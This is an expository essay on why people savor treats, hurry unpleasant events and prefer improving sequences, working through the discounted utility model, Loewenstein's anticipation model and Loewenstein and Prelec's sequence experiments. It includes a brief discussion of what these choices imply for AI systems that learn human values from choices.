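# Savoring, dread and the preference for improvement: real utility or mistakes about experience?

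## Timing choices that discounting cannot explain

Intertemporal choice is the study of decisions whose good and bad effects come at different times, such as whether to spend or save, when to take a holiday, or whether to have a tooth filled this week or next month. Since the mid-twentieth century, most economic work on these decisions has started from the discounted utility model. In this model, the value of a series of outcomes is the sum of the values of its parts, with less weight given to later parts. This fits most people's preference for $100 today over $100 next year.

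The discounting model also predicts that people will want good things early and bad things late, but they often do the opposite, saving the best for last and getting unpleasant things over with. Offered the same set of outcomes in two orders, they tend to pick the one that gets better. The four main explanations differ on whether people who choose this way are acting in their own interest or misjudging what they will feel.

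### The standard model and its two assumptions

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced discounted utility in a 1937 article. Earlier writers had treated patience as a mixture of many motives. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) begins its history with John Rae, who in 1834 listed the wish to leave something to one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. Samuelson combined all of these into a single number, the discount rate. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, a reappraisal of Samuelson's article, he mainly wanted to measure utility and used choice over time as a means to that end.

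Written out, the value of a series of outcomes x₁, x₂, … xₙ is a weighted sum:

V = w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + … + wₙu(xₙ)

Here u(x) is how good an outcome is in the period when it happens, and w is the weight that period gets. In Samuelson's version, the weight on an outcome k periods away is 1/(1 + ρ) raised to the power k, where ρ is the discount rate. At a rate of 10 percent a year, an outcome one year away counts for about 0.91 of its full value, and one ten years away counts for about 0.39.

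Discounting relies on two assumptions. The first is impatience, which means that outcomes get less weight the later they occur. The second is separability, which means that the value of one period's outcome does not depend on what happens in other periods. *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec 1993) spells out that if two series differ in only two periods, what they have in common in the other periods cannot affect which series is better. Frederick and his coauthors give the example of a person choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight. Under separability, her choice should not depend on whether she ate Italian last night. Almost nobody believes this, and Samuelson did not believe it himself. He remarked in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday and the wine he would drink tomorrow could be expected to affect his choice between wine and milk today.

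Suppose someone has two dinners to schedule, one for tonight and one for next Friday. Dinner at a good restaurant is worth 10, leftovers are worth 4, and next Friday has a weight of 0.9. (A real weekly discount would be far smaller, but the size doesn't affect the argument.) Having the restaurant dinner first gives a total of 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6, while having leftovers first gives 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. The gap of 0.6 is the difference between the weights, 0.1, times the difference between the dinners, 6. Both differences are positive whenever earlier counts more and one dinner is better than the other, so the better dinner always goes first. In a longer series, swapping a worse event with a better one that comes after it also raises the total, so the total is highest when the events run from best to worst.

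Discounting works the same way for unpleasant events. A dental appointment worth −10 today is worth only −9 if it is moved to next Friday, so a person who only discounts would postpone it, and next Friday would postpone it again.

Loewenstein and Prelec point out that discounting has odd implications when applied to a whole life. If the lifetime total is fixed, people who discount the future should want their standard of living to decline over the years and their health to get worse.

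Hyperbolic discounting, the best-known amendment to the model, does not explain these choices. It is the finding that people discount heavily over short delays and much more gently over long ones, so someone may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. This changes how fast the weights fall with delay, but the swapping argument depends only on the fact that they fall.

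### Champagne, dentists and pay rises

Exceptions to the rule are easy to find. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, began with a holiday that someone enjoys postponing, a dental appointment that someone moves to an earlier date, and an expensive bottle of champagne stored for years.

The owner of the champagne could drink it tonight but chooses to wait. With only one event at stake, only the weights matter, and the owner acts as if later counted for more. That breaks the assumption of impatience. Discounted utility can explain a delay that makes the event better. The wine may improve, the holiday may be nicer in June, and a person who skips lunch will enjoy dinner more. The conflict arises when the event stays the same and only its date moves. Even then, not every delay looks wise. Loewenstein mentions children who hoard their Halloween candy until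 it is stale and then throw it out, and adults who say they desperately need a vacation but keep putting it off.

Wanting to get a dental appointment over with is the opposite case, and it breaks the same assumption. A rotting tooth would be an ordinary reason to hurry, but people also ask for tomorrow when a routine filling would hurt just as much in three weeks. In many of the studies that Frederick and colleagues survey, a substantial share of subjects prefer to take a loss immediately rather than delay it. With dentists, though, Loewenstein observes that people put off the visit for as long as they can, then ask for the first free slot once a reminder card arrives and they can no longer postpone it indefinitely. They seem to dislike waiting for a scheduled appointment.

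A rising salary is the usual example of the third pattern, the preference for improvement. Suppose one job pays $23,000 in the first year and $1,000 more each year until it reaches $27,000, and an otherwise identical job pays the same sums in reverse. The totals are equal, but the falling salary pays more money early, so a worker who banked the surplus could spend more every year than a worker with the rising salary. In a 1991 study, Loewenstein and the economist Nachum Sicherman explained this to respondents, who still preferred the rising salary. Frederick and colleagues suggest in their defense that they may have doubted they would have the discipline to save, or felt uneasy about what a shrinking paycheck would mean.

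On its own, a preference for improving series contradicts only the assumption of impatience, since a person who gave later periods more weight would share it. It is harder to explain alongside other choices by the same people. Loewenstein and Prelec found that most students wanted a single fancy dinner sooner, while a majority wanted the better of two dinners last. No set of weights, rising or falling, produces both answers. How much a person gains by having the good dinner early depends on what else is planned, which violates separability.

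A negative discount rate, which gives later outcomes more weight, could explain these choices but not how people behave in general. Loewenstein and Prelec write in *Negative Time Preference* (1991) that someone who applied a negative rate to everything would have to cut present consumption sharply for the sake of the future, and people don't do this. They are patient about some things and impatient about others.

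These choices are not necessarily irrational. When psychologists show people that they have judged "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller", many see the error and correct it. Frederick and colleagues note that people do not react this way when shown that their timing choices conflict with discounted utility, and that they have probably made no mistake. The model also has a weak claim to be the standard for rational choice. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize a sum of discounted utilities, and he disclaimed any link between utility in his model and welfare. Still, people can be comfortable with a choice and wrong about it, as when they pay to avoid three weeks of dread that they would never have felt.

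### What people choose and what they feel

That possibility requires distinguishing between two things that economists have called utility. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, describe a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters. One works normally. The other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is indifferent between them. His decision utility, the value implied by his choices, is the same for both toasters, but his experienced utility, how good or bad life feels from moment to moment, is very different. Experienced utility includes feelings of anticipation and memory, so if he could remember the shock and spent the night dreading another, that dread would count too.

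The distinction matters a good deal to a value learner, an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or reports. In *The Value Learning Problem*, an early statement of the idea, Soares suggested building a machine that learns what to value, because a machine does what its makers program, which may not be what they intend. Much of the work since then has treated preferences as the thing to learn. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most of them never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

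Choices are informative. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which as few as two of a person's choices had as much predictive value as the instructions the person had written for an AI. But predicting choices tests decision utility, so a system that predicted the amnesiac's choices perfectly would keep handing him the toaster that hurts.

Timing choices can also mislead a value learner that assumes discounted utility. Under that model, people postpone only what is bad. If someone leaves a bottle of champagne unopened for a year despite having every chance to drink it, the learner must infer that they dislike champagne. Likewise, it must infer that someone who takes the first free dentist appointment enjoys dental work. A better model of the chooser would avoid these absurd conclusions, but there are at least four candidates, and they imply different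 answers about what an assistant that controls the person's calendar should do.

### Four explanations, and where they part

One explanation is that anticipation is itself pleasant or painful, so a person who delays a treat or gets a dental filling over with early has more good moments and fewer bad ones. Another is that improvement is good in itself, so a series that gets better is worth more than the same series in reverse, even if nobody feels any better for it. A third is that people choose badly because they expect a wait or a decline to feel better or worse than it does. Finally, people may have no settled preference until they are asked, and then apply "save the best for last" when shown a series and "sooner is better" when shown a single event.

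The account based on anticipation requires the smallest change to the standard model. In the example of the two dinners, if a week of looking forward to the restaurant is worth 1, having leftovers first comes to 14 instead of 13. That beats the 13.6 for having the restaurant first, even with the same impatient weights. Loewenstein's 1987 paper built a formal model on this idea, and economists still use it. *Why wait?* (2026) derives the result that a loss is best taken at once when the dread it causes per day outweighs the discount.

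In the example, outcomes are no longer separable, because next week's dinner affects how this week feels, but feelings still are. Kahneman and colleagues defend this combination. Whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for the better afternoon depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer, so one cannot value the afternoon's activities by themselves. But if one rates each moment by how it actually feels, the rating already includes the morning's effects, and they think it reasonable to add up the moments without regard to their order. Someone who holds that improvement is good in itself has to reject that last step, because on their view, if two lives contained the same moments, felt in the same way, the one that improves over time would still be better.

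These accounts can all be partly true. Loewenstein and Prelec call the preference for improvement "overdetermined", meaning that several causes contribute to it, and the mix of causes may differ between a salary and a root canal. The choices alone cannot distinguish the accounts, since each was made to fit those choices, but the accounts differ on four further questions.

If people who pay to shorten a wait are miserable while waiting, they are buying relief from a real feeling. If they hardly think about the event until the day comes, the case that they mispredict their feelings gets stronger. Dread may also be real while savoring mostly isn't, in which case the dentist and the champagne need different treatment. *Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences* (2026) offers a hint of this, estimating from survey data that the displeasure of anticipating losses exceeds the pleasure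 of anticipating equal gains.

Putting the best part last might also add to experienced utility through memory, since a holiday that ends well might be a pleasure to remember for years. A high score on a questionnaire afterwards is weaker evidence of this benefit, because it shows how a person judges the holiday, and someone can judge a holiday a success but seldom think of it again.

The students who wanted the fancy dinner sooner by itself but later as one of a pair were choosing between the same two Fridays at the same restaurant. If rewording the question slightly changes most people's answers, a value learner that records either answer has learned something about the wording. The preference is much harder to dismiss if it holds across wordings and people stand by it after someone shows them the alternatives.

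The last question is whether feelings count when they are real but based on a mistake. Suppose a patient dreads an operation for a month and then feels nothing during it. An earlier date would have spared him most of the dread, but so would knowing the truth about the operation. One view is that suffering counts whatever caused it, so the operation should have been moved earlier. Another is that he had reason to want his mistaken belief corrected rather than an earlier date. Better measurement won't decide between these views, because two people could agree about everything the patient felt and still disagree about whether his dread was a reason to operate sooner.

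## The view that looking forward is itself a benefit or a cost

Philosophers counted anticipation among the pleasures and pains long before economists adopted the discounting model. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, listed fourteen simple pleasures and twelve simple pains in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Both lists include expectation, and he also called the pains of expectation "pains of apprehension". He distinguished expectation from imagination. People can enjoy imagining a past or future feast, but the pleasure is one of expectation only if they believe the feast is coming.

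William Stanley Jevons, one of the economists who brought mathematics into the subject, at first gave anticipation a small role. He wrote in 1866 that people feel an expected pleasure or pain in advance, and feel it less when it is more uncertain or remote, but that this merely complicated the rest of his theory. Five years later, in *The Theory of Political Economy*, he held that the strongest feelings and motives of people with intelligence and foresight come from anticipating a long future, and that this anticipation leads people to work hard and save. He added that the feeling hardly changes from day to day when an event is a year away, but grows more acute each day when an important event is three days away.

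In *Essays on Economics*, his son, Herbert Stanley Jevons (1905), named three causes of pleasure and pain: memory of past events, sensation of present ones and anticipation of future ones. His example was a holiday, which people look forward to more if it will be long and they expect to enjoy it a lot. Their excitement builds slowly at first, then faster and faster until the eve of departure.

According to Frederick and colleagues, the Jevonses, father and son, believed that people care only about how they feel now, and provide for the future because the thought of it pleases them today. If so, patience should depend on how well people can picture the future. The economist Nassau Senior disagreed, writing in 1836 that giving up an available enjoyment is among the most painful exertions of the will. On his view, patience should depend on how much self-denial hurts. This explains impatience,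 but not why someone would put off drinking a bottle of champagne to enjoy looking forward to it.

### A kiss, a shock and a hundred hamster cages

Loewenstein brought the Jevonses' idea back into economics in 1987, although his paper credits the son's passages to the father. He first asked 30 undergraduates the most they would pay now for each of five outcomes: gaining $4, avoiding a loss of $4, avoiding a loss of $1,000, avoiding a non-lethal 110-volt electric shock, and getting a kiss from the film star of their choice. Each outcome would come immediately or after a delay of three hours, one day, three days, one year or ten years. He told the students to assume that each outcome was certain.

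In *Behavioral Economics*, a set of lecture slides, Bushong (2025) writes out the standard model's prediction about the answers. In the model, a person will pay the value of a delayed outcome times the weight for that delay. Dividing this amount by what the person will pay for the same outcome now cancels the value and leaves the weight. The ratio should therefore start at 1 and fall as the delay gets longer, in the same way for a kiss as for $4.

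The three sums of money behaved roughly as the model predicts, losing value with delay. The kiss and the shock did not. These are the students' average payments, as a multiple of what they would pay when the event was immediate:

| Delay | To get the kiss | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

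The students valued a kiss in three days more than a kiss now, and they would pay much more to avoid a shock in ten years than to avoid one today. With only 30 people, the averages are imprecise. The standard error for the kiss in three days is about 0.49, so even the highest figure in that column is less than two standard errors above 1. The questions were also hypothetical, though Loewenstein notes that experiments with real shocks had given similar results.

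He picked the kiss to exclude two ordinary reasons for waiting, preparation and scarcity. A person might want a few minutes to get ready, but it's hard to see how three days would help more than one. Raspberries are worth more in winter because there are fewer of them, whereas a film star's kiss is as rare now as it will be in three days.

Loewenstein asked about a chore as well as a shock. People named the least they would accept for spending three unpleasant hours cleaning 100 hamster cages at a psychology department's animal laboratory. They would be paid immediately and do the work during the next seven days, in a week two months away or in a week a year away. Since the money comes now in every case, someone who only discounts the future should ask for less when the work is further off. The 37 respondents asked for an average of $30 to do it in the coming week and $37 to do it in a year.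 Only two asked for less for the later date.

Besides dread, the extra $7 could reflect the nuisance of promising three hours of work a year ahead, without knowing what else will be happening that week. But discounting should have lowered the price, and for nearly everyone it didn't.

### How the model works

Loewenstein's model keeps ordinary impatience and adds the feelings that come before the event. Suppose an event starts T days from now, lasts L days and gives U units of pleasure per day while it lasts. Three more numbers describe the person and the event:

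- α (alpha) is vividness, or how strongly the thought of the event affects the person just before it happens.
- δ (delta) is the rate at which anticipation fades with distance. A person with a low δ savors or dreads even remote events.
- r is the ordinary discount rate, which applies to all feelings, including anticipation.

The model first needs the feeling at a single moment. On day t of the wait, the person looks ahead to every part of the event and feels some fraction of the pleasure it will bring. That fraction is α for a part that is about to happen, and it shrinks at the rate δ for parts further off. Adding up the parts gives the strength of anticipation on day t:

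A(t) = (α/δ) · U · (1 − e^(−δL)) · e^(−δ(T − t))

This matches the younger Jevons's holiday. The feeling is stronger when the event is longer or better, and it rises faster and faster as the day approaches. For a very brief event with a total pleasure of B, which is U times L, it reduces to:

A(t) = αB · e^(−δ(T − t))

The next step is to add up anticipation over the whole wait, discounting each day's feeling at the rate r. For the brief event, the sum is:

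αB · (e^(−rT) − e^(−δT)) / (δ − r)

The event itself, discounted for a delay of T days, is worth B · e^(−rT). Its full value today is the two together:

V(T) = B · [e^(−rT) + α · (e^(−rT) − e^(−δT)) / (δ − r)]

Loewenstein assumes that δ is greater than r because people provide for events, such as retirement, that are too distant to savor or dread.

Now take a brief pleasure that is available at once and consider moving it to tomorrow. The move adds about a day of anticipation at close to full strength, which is worth roughly α times the event. It also costs about r times the event, because the event now comes a day later. Waiting therefore pays if α is greater than r. It does not pay for ever, though. When the event is already a month off, postponing it by another day adds only a day on which it is very distant and the person hardly thinks about it, while the discount is as large as before.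 The best delay is the one at which an extra day's gain equals its cost:

T = ln[αδ / (r(α + δ − r))] / (δ − r)

As an illustration, let α be 0.1, δ be 0.3 and r be 0.01, all per day. On the eve of the event, the person gets pleasure from anticipation at a rate of 10 percent of the event's value per day. Ten days ahead, the rate is only 0.5 percent. In the formula, αδ is 0.03 and r(α + δ − r) is 0.0039, so the ratio is about 7.7 and its natural logarithm about 2.04. Dividing by 0.29 gives a best delay of about seven days. At that date the event is worth about 1.21 times what it would be worth immediately:

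| Delay in days | The event, discounted | Anticipation, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

At a discount rate of 1 percent a day, an event a year away counts for less than 3 percent of its full value. A person with this rate is very impatient but still waits a week. At a more ordinary rate of 10 percent a year, with the same vividness and fading, the best delay is about 19 days.

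### Why the dentist can wait until the reminder comes

The model predicts that people will delay brief pleasures more than long ones. A kiss lasts seconds, but people can look forward to it for days. A long event gains less from waiting. On the eve of a three-month stay abroad, most of the stay is still far away and adds little to the excitement, but delaying departure by a day postpones all of it. With the numbers in the example, the best delay for a two-week event is three days instead of seven, and an event longer than about 40 days is best started at once.

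The same holds for unpleasant events. People should get brief pains over with quickly and put off lasting ones. Loewenstein mentions the loss of a leg as something anyone would always put off.

Vividness matters because anticipation depends on having something to picture. He describes families who cannot save for retirement in the abstract but can save for a particular retirement condominium. Some school districts tried to make the harm of a car crash easier to feel by sending student drivers down a ramp in a wheeled chair that reached five miles an hour and then stopped abruptly. The ride teaches students nothing new about collisions, but it probably makes them dread one more than a table of accident statistics would.

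For a dental appointment, the last column of the table can be read as disutility. Having the filling done today has a disutility of 1. Waiting a week raises it to 1.21, because the week of dread outweighs the slight discounting of the pain. At 30 days it is back to 1, and at 90 days it is 0.55. A patient who is free to put the visit off for months will do so, since a distant appointment causes almost no dread now and the patient discounts most of what is to come. Once the reminder card limits the choice to the next two or three weeks, every date except today has a disutility above 1, so the patient asks for the first free appointment.

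The pattern depends on dread fading with distance. *Why wait?* assumes that each day of waiting brings the same amount of dread, which gives the same threshold for taking a loss at once but no later date at which the patient would rather wait. The break-even date also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 10 percent a year, it moves from 30 days to about three years, so a patient with dread this strong and a discount rate this low should go today instead of waiting a few months. The model can explain a delay of months only if the dread is weaker or the patient is more impatient.

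The kiss and the shock are harder to explain together. Both are brief, so if each student has one discount rate and one rate of fading, the two events can differ only in vividness. More vividness raises the payment ratio at every delay, so the event with the higher ratio at three days should also have the higher ratio at ten years. But the kiss had a much higher ratio than the shock at three days and a much lower one at ten years. The model could explain this if dread fades much more slowly than savoring. The kiss itself may also lose its appeal, since a student may expect to be married in ten years and no longer want it.

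The pleasure of looking forward also depends on belief, as Bentham thought. Bushong imagines a holiday package that is worth its $10,000 price only if one includes the months of looking forward to it. If the buyer can cancel the day before and get back all but $50, she will cancel, because by then she has already had the anticipation. A buyer who foresees this cannot look forward to the trip, so she never books it. If refunds are not allowed, she books and goes. Anyone who waits a week for a treat faces a similar problem if she then has the same reasons to wait another week.

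### Discounting a feeling and devaluing an event

In the model, someone who saves a kiss for next week discounts every feeling at a positive rate, even though this person looks like someone who cares more about the future than the present. Loewenstein therefore distinguishes discounting from devaluing. Discounting is the preference for having a given amount of utility earlier. Devaluing is the fall in an event's value today as its date moves further away. With r at 1 percent a day, the event in the example gains 21 percent in value when it moves from today to next week, so its devaluing is negative although the discounting is positive.

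An economist who overlooked anticipation would mistake the second for the first. The economist would calculate a discount rate of about minus 2.7 percent a day from the event's value of 1.21 at seven days. With a delay of 60 days, the estimate would be about plus 0.5 percent, half the true rate. The bias shrinks as the delay gets longer because nearly all the anticipation comes in the last few days, so further waiting adds little.

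This is a reason to doubt that a discount rate measured on one good applies to another. Loewenstein's example is a 1979 study that estimated people's discount rates from the air conditioners they bought, by comparing the purchase price with the later running costs. Those costs arrive in small amounts, mixed into the rest of the electricity bill, and hardly anyone dreads them. The buyer therefore gives them little weight, which looks like extreme impatience. The same buyer might pay extra to have a tooth filled tomorrow, to avoid dreading it for longer.

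The distinction also explains why the theory need not apply to money. The pleasure of a kiss comes when the kiss does, so a person can look forward to that moment. A person who receives $4 on Thursday need not spend it that day, so there is no particular moment to look forward to. If they can save or borrow, they have reason to use the interest rate to compare sums paid on different dates.

### What the model takes for granted

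If people forecast their feelings correctly, the view gives a strong defense of their choices that doesn't depend on their impatience. Adding up the moments in the illustration without discounting, a method Kahneman and his coauthors defend, gives 1.29 for the event with a week's wait and 1 for the event alone. The defense also doesn't assume that one order of events is better than another for its own sake. It needs only ordinary feelings, as long as those before the event are counted too.

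But Loewenstein's survey measured the payments students stated before any waiting took place. Reading those payments as a measure of feeling requires assuming that the students knew how the wait would feel, which his paper does not test. Under the model, an average of 1.78 for the kiss in three days means that three days of looking forward are worth nearly four-fifths of the kiss. But a student who expected three days of excitement and then hardly thought about the kiss would have stated the same amount as one whose expectation was right.

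Some evidence from outside the survey suggests that expectations affect how people feel. *Memory and Anticipation of Income* (Knight and Gunatilaka, 2019) used data on well-being in China to test whether past and expected future income help to explain it, as Bentham and Jevons would predict, or whether only the present matters. The results favored Bentham and Jevons. But cheerful people may expect higher incomes, which would produce some of the same pattern. And even if expecting money does make people happier, people choosing a date for a treat or a filling may not know how much anticipating it will affect them.

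The early economists also had doubts about such forecasts. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, an Austrian economist, observed in *The Positive Theory of Capital* that people rarely feel the wants they are deciding about, so they must compare imagined feelings. In a passage that Frederick and colleagues quote, he added that people imagine their future wants incompletely, especially remote ones. The elder Jevons, who made anticipation the main motive for saving, wrote in *The Theory of Political Economy* that enjoyment "usually fails to answer to the anticipations which have been formed."

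His remark is about the event, not the wait. A disappointing holiday may still have given someone a month of real pleasure beforehand. The model also requires people to predict that pleasure correctly, and they could easily overestimate or underestimate it. For example, someone who pictures the last evening before a holiday may overestimate it by forgetting how many of the earlier days will pass without a thought of the beach.

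## Preferences over whole sequences: experiments and a model

In its simple form, Loewenstein's model assigns a value to one event at a time, so two dinners are worth the sum of their separate values. Loewenstein and Prelec argued in 1993 that people also judge a series as a whole, by whether it gets better and how evenly the good parts are spread.

### Two dinners and an abrasive aunt

In the two-dinner study, 95 Harvard undergraduates were asked to ignore their own plans and choose between a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant. Eighty-six percent chose the French dinner. Of those, 80 percent wanted it on a Friday in one month rather than on a Friday in two months. But when they were to have the Greek dinner on the other Friday, 57 percent put the French dinner second.

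The pattern was the same when the alternative to the French restaurant was dinner at home. Most people eat at home on most nights, so a student who picks the French restaurant for next month has in effect already chosen to eat at home on the later Friday. Students' answers changed when the dinner at home was stated explicitly, even though this added nothing to the options.

The simple anticipation model can't explain the switch. If a French dinner is worth more in one month than in two, a Greek dinner that the person savors in the same way is also worth more sooner, but the difference is smaller, so the French dinner should still go first.

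Spacing matters too. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to the Museum of Science and Industry in Chicago to schedule two weekend trips to a city where they had once lived, one with an irritating aunt who cooks horribly and the other with former colleagues they liked a lot.

| Dates of the two trips | Chose the aunt first |
|---|---|
| This weekend and next weekend | 90% |
| This weekend and 26 weeks from now | 52% |
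| 26 weeks and 27 weeks from now | 83% |

Loewenstein and Prelec compare the two trips to magnets, which barely affect each other at a distance but can flip each other around when they are close.

Someone who gives later weekends more weight would see the aunt first whatever the dates. If they put the aunt first in any two consecutive weekends, each weekend must count for more than the one before it, so a weekend in six months must count for much more than this one. Loewenstein and Prelec treat the six-month answers as a reversal of this preference, which slightly overstates the change, since a 52 percent majority still put the aunt first. But at least 35 of the 48 people put the aunt first in both pairs of consecutive weekends, and only 25 did so when the trips were six months apart, so at least ten people must have switched.

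Anticipation could explain part of the pattern. A week is long enough to look forward to seeing friends or to dread seeing an aunt, while six months adds little more of either feeling and a lot more discounting. But anticipation doesn't easily explain why five people in six chose to see the aunt first when the trips were 26 and 27 weeks away. With numbers like those in the earlier illustration, an event that far away is well past its best delay, so another week makes it worth less, and people should prefer to see the friends first.

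Loewenstein and Prelec argue that the wish for improvement outweighs impatience when people see events as one series. People are more likely to see them this way when the events are similar, regularly spaced and not too far apart. Otherwise they think about each event separately, and impatience has more influence.

### Why people spread out their treats

Improvement alone doesn't explain what people want when there are three weekends to fill. In the 1987 paper, Loewenstein gave 37 Yale undergraduates a choice between A and B, and then between C and D:

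| Option | This weekend | Next weekend | Two weekends from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fancy French dinner | Eat at home | Eat at home |
| B | Eat at home | Fancy French dinner | Eat at home |
| C | Fancy French dinner | Eat at home | Fancy lobster dinner |
| D | Eat at home | Fancy French dinner | Fancy lobster dinner |

In the first choice, 84 percent of the 37 students preferred B, which delays the French dinner, but in the second, 57 percent preferred C, which doesn't. The 1991 and 1993 papers give 54 percent for C, a difference of one student. On either figure, at least 14 students must have chosen both B and C.

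These preferences break separability. C is A with a lobster dinner on the third weekend, and D is B with the same change. Under discounted utility, the dinner adds the same utility to both, so anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C.

A simple liking for improvement would also favor D, the only one of the four that gets better every weekend. Ordinary loss aversion, in which people mind a drop more than they enjoy an equal rise, would favor D over C too, because C has a drop after the first weekend and D has none. Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation is that people like to spread good things out. B and C spread them more evenly than A, which ends with two dull weekends, or D, which puts both good dinners at the end.

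Loewenstein's original explanation relied on savoring. Someone with a lobster dinner two weekends away is already looking forward to it, and will look forward to it more next weekend, when it is closer. If extra pleasure matters less the more of it a person already has, the French dinner does more good this weekend than next. On this account, spreading pleasures evenly is valuable only because it gets pleasure to the weeks that have least.

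Loewenstein and Prelec also tested whether people were reacting only to the change from one weekend to the next. They extended the plan to five weekends by adding dinners at home, with the French dinner on the first or third weekend and the lobster, when included, on the fifth. In every plan with the lobster, the fourth weekend's dinner was at home, so moving the French dinner did not alter the change from the fourth weekend to the fifth. Of 51 museum visitors, 88 percent delayed the French dinner when there was no lobster, but only about half did when there was.

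A deadline can also change the spacing. Another 101 visitors said when they would use two coupons for free restaurant dinners. With no time limit, the median choices were 2 weeks for the first dinner and 8 weeks for the second. With a two-year limit, the medians were 4 weeks and 26 weeks. A time limit only removes options, so it should affect only people who would otherwise wait longer than two years, by making them go sooner. Instead, people seem to have treated the two years as a period over which to spread the dinners.

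### A value for the shape of a series

Loewenstein and Prelec built a model that combines the two motives. It adds three parts:

Value = total utility + β × net improvement + σ × departure from even spreading

The last two parts compare the actual series with one that has the same total, spread evenly. For each period t, the deviation is what the person would have received by then at an even pace, minus what they have actually received:

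dₜ = (t/n) × (total utility) − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₜ)

Here n is the number of periods and u is the utility of each one. A positive deviation means the person has had less than an even share so far, so the remaining periods are better on average than the past ones. Net improvement is the sum of the deviations, and departure from even spreading is the sum of their absolute values. A person with a positive β (beta) likes improvement, and a person with a negative σ (sigma) likes even spreading.

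If dinner at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2, option A is (1, 0, 0). Its total is 1, so an even pace would be a third of a unit per weekend. After one weekend the person has had 1, so the deviation is 0.33 − 1 = −0.67. After two weekends it is 0.67 − 1 = −0.33. After the last weekend it is always zero, because the person has received the full total. The deviations sum to −1, which is the net improvement, and their absolute sizes sum to 1, which is the departure from even spreading. If β is 0.1 and σ is −0.2, A is worth 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.70.

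The same steps give the other values:

| Option | d₁ | d₂ | Net improvement | Departure from even spreading | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0, 0) | −0.67 | −0.33 | −1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| B (0, 1, 0) | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| C (1, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.90 |
| D (0, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.80 |

B scores higher than A, and C scores higher than D, which matches the students' choices. B improves more than A and is also more even. D improves more than C, but its good dinners are so bunched at the end that the loss from uneven spreading exceeds the gain from improvement.

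The result depends on σ being larger than β in absolute value. If β were 0.2 and σ were −0.1, the person would choose B and D. Making the lobster dinner better doesn't relax this condition. Making it only as good as the French dinner, as Loewenstein and Prelec did in 1991, tightens it, so that σ must be more than three times as large as β in absolute value. Yet they expected β to be the larger for most people, who would like improvement strongly and spreading less. Such a person would never switch from B to C. The model can explain the students who switched only if they cared more about spreading than Loewenstein and Prelec thought typical.

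The model explains the coupon results more easily. A single treat departs least from even spreading when it falls in the middle of the period, and the middle of two years is later than the middle of whatever shorter period people have in mind when nobody sets a limit.

To explain the aunt example, Loewenstein and Prelec add discounting, with weights taken from choices about single events. Two consecutive weekends get almost the same discount, so the preference for improvement determines which trip comes first. When the trips are six months apart, the difference in discount is large enough to counteract that preference.

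### How well the model fits

Loewenstein and Prelec tested the simpler version, without discounting, by asking 52 museum visitors to imagine five weekends: one very enjoyable, two moderately enjoyable and two boring. The visitors rated all 30 possible orders from 1 to 10. Estimates of β were positive for 77 percent of visitors, meaning they liked improvement, and estimates of σ were negative for 67 percent, meaning they liked spreading.

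The average correlation between a person's ratings and the model's predictions was 0.52 when the moderate weekend was valued halfway between the other two. For discounted utility with the same number of free parameters, the correlation was 0.38, and only because later weekends were given more weight for most people. When Loewenstein and Prelec required discounted utility to discount the future or treat all weekends equally, the correlation fell to 0.08.

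The model does much better than discounting, but it underrated the most popular order. That order, which had an average rating of 7.3 against a predicted 6.0, alternated moderate and boring weekends, starting with a moderate one, and ended with the very enjoyable one. A steady rise from boring to very enjoyable got 6.1, below the favorite, while a steady fall got 3.3, the lowest rating of all. The model also overrated every order with two boring weekends in a row, because its measure of spreading covers the whole series and gives no special weight to adjacent weekends.

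A second study tested separability directly. In it, 57 visitors rated 18 of the original orders and 18 others with two very enjoyable weekends and only one boring one. Loewenstein and Prelec took groups of orders that shared the same boring weekend, replaced that weekend with a very enjoyable one, and checked whether people ranked the orders in each group differently. If preferences were separable, the ranking would stay the same. It often changed, and in 29 of 36 comparisons it changed in the direction the model predicted.

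These weekends were all imaginary and, at worst, boring. Loewenstein and Prelec say it is an open question how well the model works for losses. They also did not test whether people would stick to a plan that improves over time, and someone who schedules the good weekend last may give in and take it early.

### Several causes, one formula

Loewenstein and Prelec propose three main causes of the preference for improvement. One is savoring and dread, as in Loewenstein's model.

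Another possible explanation is adaptation combined with loss aversion. People get used to what they have and notice changes from it. A rising series feels like a run of gains and a falling one like a run of losses, and losses hurt more than equal gains please. Contrast could have a similar effect, as when a dull weekend makes the next one seem better.

The third cause is recency, the tendency for the most recent part of an experience to stand out most. People who judge a plan by imagining how they will look back on it may give its ending too much weight.

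*Subjective functions* (2025) offers another possible explanation for the preference for improvement. It considers an agent that tries to maximize its expected prediction error, meaning how much better things turn out than it had estimated. Until the agent reaches its goal, this is roughly how fast its estimate of value is rising, so it will prefer rewards that increase.

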